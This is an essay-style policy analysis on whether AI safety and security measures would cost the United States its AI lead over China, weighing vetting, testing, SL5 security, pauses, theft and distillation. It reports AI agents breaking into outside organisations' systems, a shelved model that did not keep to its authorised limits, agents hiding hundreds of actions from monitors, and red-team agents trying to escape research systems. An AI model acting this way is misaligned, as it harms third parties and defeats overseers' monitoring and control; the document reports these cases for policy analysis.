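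David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, relied on this distinction when he answered Amodei. He said he supported companies that chose to slow down, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks opposes a general slowdown, and a voluntary delay loses as much time as a regulated one, but his position makes sense if he expects only some companies to stop while others maintain the national lead. He also said he couldn't see what the companies saw in their laboratories, which is a reason to leave the decision to them. Amodei would reply that voluntary action by one company is not enough, because the danger also comes from the others.

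Johnson's warning that the country would "lose the race" involves a third shift, from going slower to being overtaken. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, both countries would otherwise advance at the same pace, and new precautions slow the United States by 10%. The lead then shrinks by 1.2 months a year, and China draws level after 80 months, or nearly seven years. If the precautions slow the United States by 50%, China draws level after 16 months. If China is already closing the gap by two months a year, it catches up in four years without the precautions and in two and a half with a 10% slowdown.

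The word "race" also suggests a finishing line, and the claim "Whoever wins AI, wins" depends on there being one. If there is one, such as a model so powerful that its owner can stop everyone else from building another, the lead matters most when somebody crosses it. A delay that leaves the United States a month ahead at that point might be harmless, while one that leaves it a month behind might be a disaster. If there is no finishing line, nobody wins, and the country might later regain whatever lead it lost.

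### Vetting the people who can reach the weights

Vetting is security work, so it can protect a country's lead as well as reduce it. If vetting removes a 10% annual chance of a theft that would shorten the country's lead by six months, it saves an average of 0.6 months of lead a year, or 5% of a year's progress. The country then keeps more of its lead with vetting than without it, as long as vetting slows development by less than 5%. This comparison hardly depends on the value premise, because the gain and the loss are both measured in months of lead.

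The bargain gets worse if a thief can't build on what he has stolen, since the American lead would then recover while the slowdown continued. It also gets worse if vetting drives away good researchers. Abiri cites a finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China. A laboratory that refused to employ any of them might lose much more than 5% of its speed. Checking only the few people with direct access to the weights would slow a laboratory far less than checking everybody. The competitive argument is therefore quite a weak reason to avoid vetting altogether, though it is a reason to keep vetting narrow.

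### Testing a model for weapons misuse

Testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon doesn't prevent theft, so the argument can't fail here for the same reason it fails for vetting. Its weak point here is the drag premise. Testing usually starts once there is a model to test, and other engineers can begin work on the next model in the meantime. Three weeks of testing may delay a release by three weeks, and cost the company three weeks of sales, without delaying the next model. If unreleased models count toward the national lead, the testing has barely reduced it.

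Testing slows development more when it uses computing power or people that the next model needs, or when it finds a problem that takes months to fix. In the second case, the tests have also found a real danger, so the argument depends on the value premise. A defender of speed can say that precautions achieve little if a Chinese developer soon publishes an equally capable model without safeguards. This objection is serious, but with an eight-month lead the precautions could still provide up to eight months of protection. By this reasoning, a longer lead makes testing more useful because the world depends on the leader's safeguards for longer.

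### Pausing a training run

The competitive argument is strongest against a pause. If every leading American developer stops training for three months and no Chinese developer does, the national lead could shrink by the full three months. Unlike vetting, a pause does not recover any of that time by preventing theft. Trump's talk of brakes fits this case well. A proposal like Amodei's counters the lead premise by trying to slow the rival too, which works only if each side can tell whether the other has stopped.

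Even a pause in training can set a company back by less time than the pause lasts, because engineers can prepare the next run and the chips can do other work. If the company stopped because the model had begun to break out of its test environment, it might have been unable to use the finished model anyway. The benefit of a pause also varies. Repairing a known fault removes a risk that engineers can describe, but a pause taken out of general unease may remove no risk unless the company does something useful with the time.

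## How much safety and security work slows development

Most safety and security work happens alongside research, and even the company may not know how much it slows that research. Drag is the share of development speed that a developer loses to this work. The length of a pause in training, by contrast, is easy to state because a pause has start and end dates.

Spending money on safety and security is different from spending engineers' time on them, though people often treat the two as the same. A company that spends $25 million on testing can raise more money, but it can't recover three weeks that its best engineers spent rebuilding the training system.

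### A working day under SL5

Brianna Rosen said in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were not fully at SL3. In World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, a Chinese-language account of the Financial Times report, she acknowledges that stronger protection through isolated systems, tight control of suppliers and limits on staff access slows companies down and has a real economic cost. She gives no figure, but she wants the companies to do more, so she has little reason to exaggerate these effects.

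Thiergart and colleagues give no figure either, but their draft standard for SL5 shows where developers would lose time. The air gap would affect everyone, because researchers constantly fetch code libraries, datasets and competitors' papers from the internet. Under the draft, every file, even a configuration file, has to wait for screening, and a person may have to review whatever the software flags. Stricter screening delays more harmless files, and each company has to decide how to balance security against delay. The draft also bans cameras, microphones and video calls from Red Zones, so researchers who need to make a call have to leave the room.

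OpenAI has tried a small part of an air gap. It now trains its frontier models in an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI says live internet access isn't necessary for training or for most evaluation, which suggests that this part of an air gap may not slow development much. But OpenAI cut off only its models, so its researchers can presumably still look things up online. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also distinguishes these research settings from the ones in which customers use its released models.

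The rules on code would probably slow researchers more than the lack of an internet connection would. People who study a model's internals often write a few lines, look at the result and change them. In the weight enclaves, they would have to get each change tested and signed before running it. Suppose a researcher normally tries 20 small changes in an eight-hour day, each depending on the result of the last. She would manage about three a day if testing and signing added two hours to each change, and about 14 if they added ten minutes. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on how long testing and signing take, which the draft doesn't give.

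Looser rules elsewhere on the network reduce this slowdown. A researcher could test a training method there on a less dangerous model and take only the finished code into an enclave. This helps less with studying behaviour that appears only in the strongest model, as some safety researchers do.

The limit on outgoing data can also hinder research. To stay under it, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing "thinking tokens", the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, or sending out only combined results. They also suggest having the strongest model write a plan for an experiment and letting weaker models outside the enclave carry it out. All of these save bandwidth, but a researcher who sees only the answer may miss an odd step in the reasoning, and the weaker models may carry out the plan badly.

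Keeping each enclave in one building does little to slow development as long as the building can hold the whole training run. If a run outgrows the building, the problem is serious because enclaves are not allowed to connect to each other directly over a network. Suppose the machines in a run normally combine what they have learned every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. Couriers with encrypted drives might manage one exchange a day. Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that small models could train well while communicating 500 times less, using a method called DiLoCo. In this example, that would still require almost six exchanges a day.

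The people designing SL5 are still trying to measure how much security slows development. Their projects include "benchmarking researcher productivity" under an air gap, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS.

The Task Force's plan for activating SL5 at six months' notice could limit the slowdown. If a company has already built the rooms and ordered the chips, most of the slowdown starts only when it switches over. If SL5 slowed research by 20%, a company running it permanently would lose 2.4 months every year, but one that needed it for a single critical year would lose that only once, plus any time lost in the changeover. But IST warns that on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI systems have automated AI research, the point at which the draft's designers most expect companies to need it.

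### Alexander's 1 to 2%

The best-known estimate for safety work is far lower, at 1 to 2% of the cost of training a model. It comes from Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* and covers concrete safety demands, such as those in California's and New York's laws. Alexander says these laws include whistleblower protections and required tests for catastrophic abilities.

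He starts with the tests, estimating that two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already do similar work on about $5 million and $15 million a year. Salaries are higher at OpenAI, so he allows $25 million for the company to do the same. He expects GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the testing would add at most about a thousandth of the training cost. People he asked at AI labs said most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times as high, or 1%. He adds perhaps another 1% for the demands he expects next, which are external safety audits and chips that report their location.

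He compares this with the American advantage in computing power. He estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which he thinks is worth a lead of one to two years. If training cost 2% more, the United States could train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best instead of 10 times.

His figures also imply a delay in days. If a tenfold advantage is worth a time T, and each further multiplication of computing power takes about equally long, then adding a share c to costs sets a developer back by

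T × log₁₀(1 + c)

| Added cost of training | American advantage, starting from 10 times | Delay, if a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 times | 2 to 3 days |
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 15 to 30 days |
| 100% | 5 times | 3.6 to 7.2 months |

These delays don't accumulate. A developer that always pays 2% more stays a few days behind where it would have been, whereas one whose researchers work 2% more slowly falls about another week behind every year.

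The weakest input to Alexander's estimate is the multiplier of ten, which he bases on conversations with an unstated number of people. It also expresses delay as an amount of money, but a test that holds up the next training run for three weeks sets the company back three weeks, whatever the run costs. The second 1% is also a guess, and he says he doesn't know the details of the demands behind it.

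The result also depends on the assumed training cost. His figure of $25 billion is more than 300 times the $78 million that RAND cites for GPT-4. If the next model cost $2.5 billion, the tests would add 1% to that cost before the multiplier and 10% after it. The tests alone would add 10% to the cost of a start-up's $250 million training run. His conclusion is therefore most reliable for the largest companies, to which these laws mostly apply.

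Alexander concedes that his estimate could be too low by a factor of ten, and that there might be ten such burdens. Both would have to be true for the burdens to double the cost of training and set the country back by roughly four to seven months, a delay that would matter a great deal.

He leaves out SL5 and unilateral pauses, so his figure doesn't show whether the slowdown from those would be acceptable. He also thinks some rules are much more burdensome than safety tests. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it for discrimination every year, and lets the people affected appeal. This burdens thousands of small users in the practical application of AI, which he considers China's strongest area. The complaint that regulation slows AI may therefore be true of Colorado's law but not of testing for bioweapons.

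Alexander isn't sure that safety rules slow the country down overall, partly because an accident could frighten the government into much harsher rules. Suppose testing takes three days and halves the chance of an accident that would lead to a six-month ban on training. Testing would then save time on average if the chance of such an accident without testing was above about 3%. But nobody has shown that testing would halve the chance.

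### Costs that developers have measured

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though the figure varies widely. If the monitored activity took up 40% of a company's computing power, monitoring it would use another 8%. By Alexander's conversion, that would delay development by 12 to 24 days, several times his estimate for the laws.

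False alarms would also slow development. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A training run that stopped for two hours a day would lose about 8% of its time.

Engineers can quickly reduce a safeguard's overhead. In early 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that their filters against dangerous questions, called constitutional classifiers, increased the computing power needed to run a model by 23.7%. About a year later, they described a version that added about 1%. These filters slow the service to customers, not research, but the overhead of OpenAI's monitoring may also fall quickly. OpenAI also expects its models to do most security work soon.

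Time spent on testing has also shrunk. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving some testers only days. Six months is a long delay for a product, though OpenAI could work on other things in the meantime. A few days of testing can hardly slow a country's AI development, but it may miss many problems.

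### The stoppages of 2026

The largest known delays came from stoppages at OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Much of the halted work was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or reach the internet | From the Hugging Face incident until each job passed a review |
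| OpenAI | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Training in higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks |

OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August a significant number of jobs involving its Astra model were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment research first, so the delay was presumably longer for capability research.

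But most of the company kept working during the August pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face attack. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $15 million in under seven hours.

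The effect on Astra was also limited. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI had paused the model's development, which could delay its release. OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers on 3 September, so the pause announced in August delayed that first release by at most 27 days.

The September pause was broader. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI used the pause to strengthen security and had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings. The two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days, or about 7% of a year. The delay could be shorter, because people used the time for other work, or longer, because the largest run and many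 smaller jobs stayed on hold beyond the two weeks.

OpenAI delayed a product when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that, in internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI lost the sales but could still study the model.

Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to the repairs. If each spent a month on them, the repairs took 12.5 years of engineering time. Anthropic could have spent that time on its next model, though some of it went into systems that its researchers will keep using.

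None of these stoppages applied to other companies. So, as in the example of companies A and B, the national lead shrank by less than OpenAI's delay, if it shrank at all.

### Why the work came after the incidents

Before July, OpenAI monitored the uses of its models that it considered riskiest, but not every training run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring of all such training runs for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It could have done this sooner, but the benefits of monitoring are harder to see than a competitor releasing a model first. A company that spends 20% more on monitoring and has no incident can't easily tell whether the monitoring prevented one.

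According to Axios, Anthropic once promised to stop training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew the promise in February 2026. Six months later it stopped some training anyway, in response to break-ins that had already happened rather than under a condition set in advance.

RAND's study of other dangerous industries found that oversight bodies had set up compliance regimes because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. An incident makes a company's management briefly willing to spend money on security, but starting then is more disruptive. Training can continue while engineers build a secure replacement for a running system, unless that system is found to be unsafe, in which case training has to wait until the replacement is ready.

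With planning, the same work would therefore probably have caused shorter delays than those of 2026, but finishing it may take longer than those delays suggest. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this. If some of the fixes fail, OpenAI may have to stop training again.

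### What secrecy has done to research

Limiting what each researcher knows could slow development more than guarding files does, because it is hard to build on ideas you haven't heard of. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), by the economist Daniel Gross, studies an extreme case. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office placed more than 11,000 patent applications under secrecy orders, which halted their examination and barred the inventors from publishing their ideas or filing them abroad. The government lifted nearly all of the orders when the war ended.

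Gross compared inventions and technical fields that came under the orders with others that didn't. Secrecy reduced and delayed inventions that built on the hidden ones, and it held back commercial use. Affected companies moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. The orders also seem to have succeeded in keeping sensitive technology out of public view.

Gross's findings on wartime secrecy apply best to a government order that forbids AI companies to publish their methods. They apply less to limits on what employees can share within one company, since Gross studied what outsiders could learn. The leading AI companies already keep many of their best methods from one another, so further secrecy would do less harm than it did among wartime inventors who had expected to publish. The effects Gross found also took years to develop, and he did not measure how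 much a laboratory slows down in its first six months of secrecy.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is closer to the case of a single laboratory. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, let people know only what their own jobs required. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, he claimed that this rule had greatly improved efficiency by making them "stick to their knitting". The physicist Leo Szilard disagreed, telling Congress in 1945 that the rule had kept scientists from realising that they could produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb, which they should have known 18 months earlier. Neither man was neutral, since Groves was defending his own rule and Szilard had fought it for years.

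Richard Feynman's story about the computing group at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, at least includes figures. Young army technicians ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the calculations were for, and they solved three problems in nine months. After Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission for Feynman to tell them, they solved nine problems in three months, which is nine times the rate. Secrecy can't have been the only cause of the slow start, because Feynman took charge of the group at about the same time and the technicians invented better methods, including a way to work on several problems at once. Feynman was also recalling these figures 30 years later.

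An AI researcher whose work is compartmentalized would know what her own project was for, unlike Feynman's technicians. But she would lose the chance to combine her results with someone else's, which is what Szilard complained about. Los Alamos avoided some of this by letting its scientists discuss the whole problem with each other. This openness sped up the work, but it also made one of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, more useful as a Soviet spy.

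### Evidence from ordinary software and regulation

The 2016 *State of DevOps* report, a survey of more than 4,600 technical staff, found that the organisations that delivered software fastest and most reliably spent half as much time fixing security problems as the slowest ones. The faster organisations tended to build security checks into daily work instead of leaving them for the end.

Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, who worked on those surveys, reported in their 2018 book, *Accelerate*, that teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board delivered changes more slowly, and that their changes failed just as often as other teams' did. This suggests that a company moving towards SL5 should automate the testing and signing of code as far as it can, without requiring committee approval. Thiergart and colleagues' draft would allow much of this, although it requires human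 review in places.

The surveys can't show that security made anyone faster, because the answers were self-reported and good engineers may be good at both security and working quickly. Few of the companies were trying to stop a foreign intelligence service. The findings therefore probably apply quite well to SL1 and SL2, where much of the work is good engineering, but poorly to measures such as shielded rooms and escorts.

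Abiri argues more broadly that well-designed regulation often helps innovation because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Much of the research he relies on is about environmental rules. He cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who concluded that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That is evidence against the warning that regulation could kill an industry. But a car maker has years to adapt to an emissions limit, and a delay that is small for it could use up much of an AI lead measured in months.

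### What slows Chinese developers

The effect of safety and security work on a national lead depends on how much more it slows one country's developers than the other's. If American developers lose 5% of their speed and Chinese developers lose 3%, an otherwise stable American lead shrinks by 2% of a year, or about a week, every year. An estimate that assumes Chinese developers lose no speed will overstate how much the lead shrinks.

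Chinese developers do have rules to follow, though most of them concern content. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in China and could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 spells out much of the work:

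- People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% have to be acceptable.
- The company keeps a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords.
- It keeps at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers have to be acceptable.
- It keeps at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them.

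The checking alone takes little work. At two minutes per item, one person could check 4,000 items of training data in about 133 hours, but passing is harder. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the whole process had taken months. One company's experience may not be typical, but months is much longer than the delay Alexander's figures imply for American safety laws.

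The rules mainly delay public release, however. They exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory can start on its next model while the last one waits for approval. By the end of 2024 the authorities had registered 302 generative AI services, so the process hadn't stopped Chinese companies from releasing models. As with American testing, the rules probably slow research much less than sales. But some of the compliance work, such as filtering training data and retraining a model that gives forbidden answers, does use engineers and computing power that could have gone into better models.

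American chip controls slow Chinese developers far more than Chinese censors do. Alexander cites Institute for Progress projections that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. He says this advantage would fall to about two times if the government allowed American companies to sell advanced chips to China. He estimates that a drop from ten times to two would shorten the American lead by 8 to 17 months, compared with less than a week for the safety laws.

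## Whether a lead survives theft and copying

The argument that safety work would lose the United States its lead in AI depends on the lead being real and on speed being able to preserve it. Losing a few days to safety tests matters little if the United States is a long way ahead, or if Chinese spies copy each American model as soon as it exists, which is roughly what Edouard Harris claimed.

### How long the lead is

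Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every frontier model between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. CAISI (2026) treats AI models like students sitting an exam whose questions vary in difficulty. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, the chance of a correct answer is

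1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability, θ, from its results, then finds the date when the best American model had the same ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results put the same model only about two months behind. The difference came from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one maths contest, so the contest couldn't show which was better. CAISI also used an unpublished test, which developers can't tune their models to, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GPT-5.5 scored 78% on it and DeepSeek's model 44%. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result, but it committed to its set of tests before it knew the scores.

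Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking, but that the gap narrowed this year (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models on a combined score, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on the same score, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
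| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) | GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, and American models | About 6 months overall, about 4 in hacking |
| UK AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models on 70 narrow hacking tests | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |

The gap seems to be larger on harder tasks. The British and American institutes jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17, on average, of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test on 41 software flaws, the best American models found a way to run any code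 on the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The institutes didn't convert these results into a lead in months.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones differ partly because analysts calculate the gap differently. Suppose the best American score was 140 in January and 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in October. It is nine months behind the January model, three months behind the July model, and six months behind a straight line drawn between the two American scores. scaling01 sets out these options in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers smooth lines.

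Some people measure the gap between American and Chinese AI in percentages. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October and called that the lowest on record, so the two figures presumably come from different data. A gap that looks small as a percentage can still amount to months. If the best score on some scale rises by 5% a year, a model that is 2.7% behind is six and a half months behind.

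All of these figures cover models that the public can use or download. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, therefore adds two months to the American lead, based on its author's personal estimate.

The lead may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could reach nine months, because the US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips elsewhere in Asia and American companies have made their models harder to copy. Neither cause involves American companies working faster.

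Abiri objects to the lead premise on the grounds that advantages in AI disappear within months, citing a fall in the gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He is right about any single model, since a Chinese company will probably match it in well under a year. But the United States can stay seven months ahead indefinitely if its companies keep releasing better models. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, put the Chinese lag at three to six months in May 2025, and it has not closed since. A one-off burst of speed probably wouldn't produce a lasting advantage, but there is a real lead to preserve.

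### Stolen weights and stolen methods

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. Harris and his anonymous insiders say it happens regularly, and Vice President Vance has said authoritarian regimes have stolen AI, but neither has identified a stolen model.

People with good reason to mention such a theft tend to cite other things. The Cipher Brief argues for guarding unreleased models against China and names two incidents at AI developers, both involving methods: a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messages, which exposed details of how its systems were designed, and the charges against the Google engineer. Anthropic attributes China's progress to talented researchers, loopholes in the chip controls and distillation.

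The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no theft has happened. The thief wants to keep it quiet, the victim may not know, and an intelligence agency that finds out may classify it. But Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that theft is not routine. A company that had the weights of Anthropic's Claude could question its own copy as much as it liked. It would not need to create thousands of fake accounts and pay for the answers, which Anthropic says several Chinese companies did.

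The size of the gap is also evidence against Harris's claim that there is no lead to lose. If Chinese companies regularly received the newest American weights, their best models should be less than seven months behind. The gap in public models exists despite any theft so far. Harris could still be right if the Chinese government steals models and doesn't share them with its companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about something similar, a model trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security service. Such a model would not appear in any benchmark. On the public evidence, though, Harris's claim is probably wrong.

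Security can do more about stolen weights than about stolen methods or any other way of losing the lead. Nobody has published an estimate of how many months of Chinese progress came from stolen methods, and one would be hard to make because a stolen idea looks much like one developed independently.

### Distillation

Training a model on another model's answers is called distillation, and a developer can target particular skills by choosing the questions. CNAS, a Washington think tank, lists ordinary uses, such as a company making a small, cheap version of its own large model (CNAS, 2026). OpenAI sells tools for doing this. The dispute is over adversarial distillation, in which a company copies a competitor's model without permission.

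On 12 February 2026 OpenAI accused Chinese competitors of copying its models, and Anthropic made a similar accusation on 23 February, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that Anthropic named DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, and alleged that they had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. About 13 million of these were MiniMax's and focused on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. In April the White House complained of "industrial-scale campaigns".

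Anthropic then wrote to two senators about Alibaba, alleging 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. By September the figure given for Alibaba was 151 million, and ChinaTalk adds that Xiaomi was collecting its customers' coding sessions with Claude.

Several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that many people called Anthropic hypocritical, since it had trained its own models on text scraped from the internet. Anthropic replied that distillation is legitimate when developers follow the rules on licensed, open-source technology. Its critics had a point, because Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). But Anthropic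 could still be losing its lead even if it is hypocritical. The better reason for doubt is that Anthropic counted the exchanges itself, and those counts don't measure how much a Chinese model improved.

The Institute for Progress has tried to estimate how much copying shrinks the American lead, in work that ChinaTalk summarises. It calculates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. The measured lead is about half that, so something other than computing power must explain the difference. The institute attributes about 6.5 months to distillation, using evidence such as DeepSeek's published experiments in distilling its R1 model. The evidence is scarce, and the estimate could easily be out by several months.

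Sources also disagree about how good the copies are. A White House memorandum from April says they don't match the original's full performance, though they may appear to on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but no longer always holds, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Kimi K3's weakness at the hardest hacking tasks fits the White House's view better, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain that weakness. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones but not level with them.

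The security measures that protect weights do almost nothing to stop copiers who use the model as paying customers. An air gap would stop them, but it would also cut off every other customer. Companies have instead started to hide the reasoning their models write before answering, and to look for accounts that behave like copiers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut what copiers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now do so in under 1%.

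ChinaTalk lists ways to get round these defences. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding ability is even harder to protect, because customers have to see the code and the actions that produced it, and someone copying the model can check whether the code works by running it. Anthropic also expects attackers to find ways round its safeguards.

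### Ideas, people and independent work

Rivals can learn much without stealing anything. Researchers publish, talk at parties and change jobs, and when a company announces a new ability, everybody learns that it is possible. Epoch AI compares this with the four-minute mile, which other runners managed once they knew it could be done. A small team of academics with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies released their own.

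A company in second place can also save money by waiting. American companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and reinforcement learning environments, but according to ChinaTalk, the sellers often offer the same material more widely, and for far less, a few months later.

A developer can publish less, and most of the leading ones already do, but it can't hide a product from the people who use it. Restrictions on former staff, like those in the draft standard for SL5, may delay the loss of a method, but former staff will still know it. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists researchers who return to China, along with espionage, smuggled chips and distillation, among the ways that American work contributes to Chinese models.

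Chinese developers do a good deal of their work without theft or copying, and security measures at American companies don't affect that work. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that DeepSeek got more out of fewer chips than anyone expected, and that more of China's best researchers now stay in the country to work. DeepSeek is also trying to move from American chips to Huawei's.

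Chinese companies would need better methods to make up for their shortage of chips. Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason to expect companies with less computing power to find such methods faster, since companies with more can run more experiments. Chinese companies also publish many of their methods, so American companies can use them too.

### If the leader slows down

The argument that the United States would lose its lead by doing safety work assumes that China would keep going at the same speed while the United States slowed. That can't be quite right if Chinese companies get about half their position from following American ones. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind others, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

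If American companies kept building at full speed but tested each model for another six months before releasing it, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to distil it. The true gap might not shrink and could even grow. The public gap would shrink, because the American models on sale would be older.

Slowing development itself reduces the lead more. By the Institute for Progress's figures, a 16-fold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months. If each doubling is worth about the same, American companies could give up half their computing power, lose a little over three months, and still be ahead, though by much less. The ChinaTalk article concludes that such limits would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

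The argument is weaker if the new defences against distillation work as well as Anthropic and OpenAI say, because Chinese companies will then soon depend much less on fresh American models, and holding models back will deprive them of less. A company that keeps its best model unreleased for six months also gives spies six months to steal something that nobody can copy any other way. Good security therefore matters more under a policy of delay than under the present policy.

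Amodei, who wants a slower pace, treats the lead as the most time democracies could give up before Chinese projects pulled ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would make it safe to slow down, and none had a clear answer. David Sacks, the former White House official, has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month counts, though he could say the latter about a lead of almost any length.

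### The dispute over open weights

A developer can also give its model away. Most of China's best models are open-weight, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed American companies because it came close to the frontier and anyone would soon be able to download it. Reports followed that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

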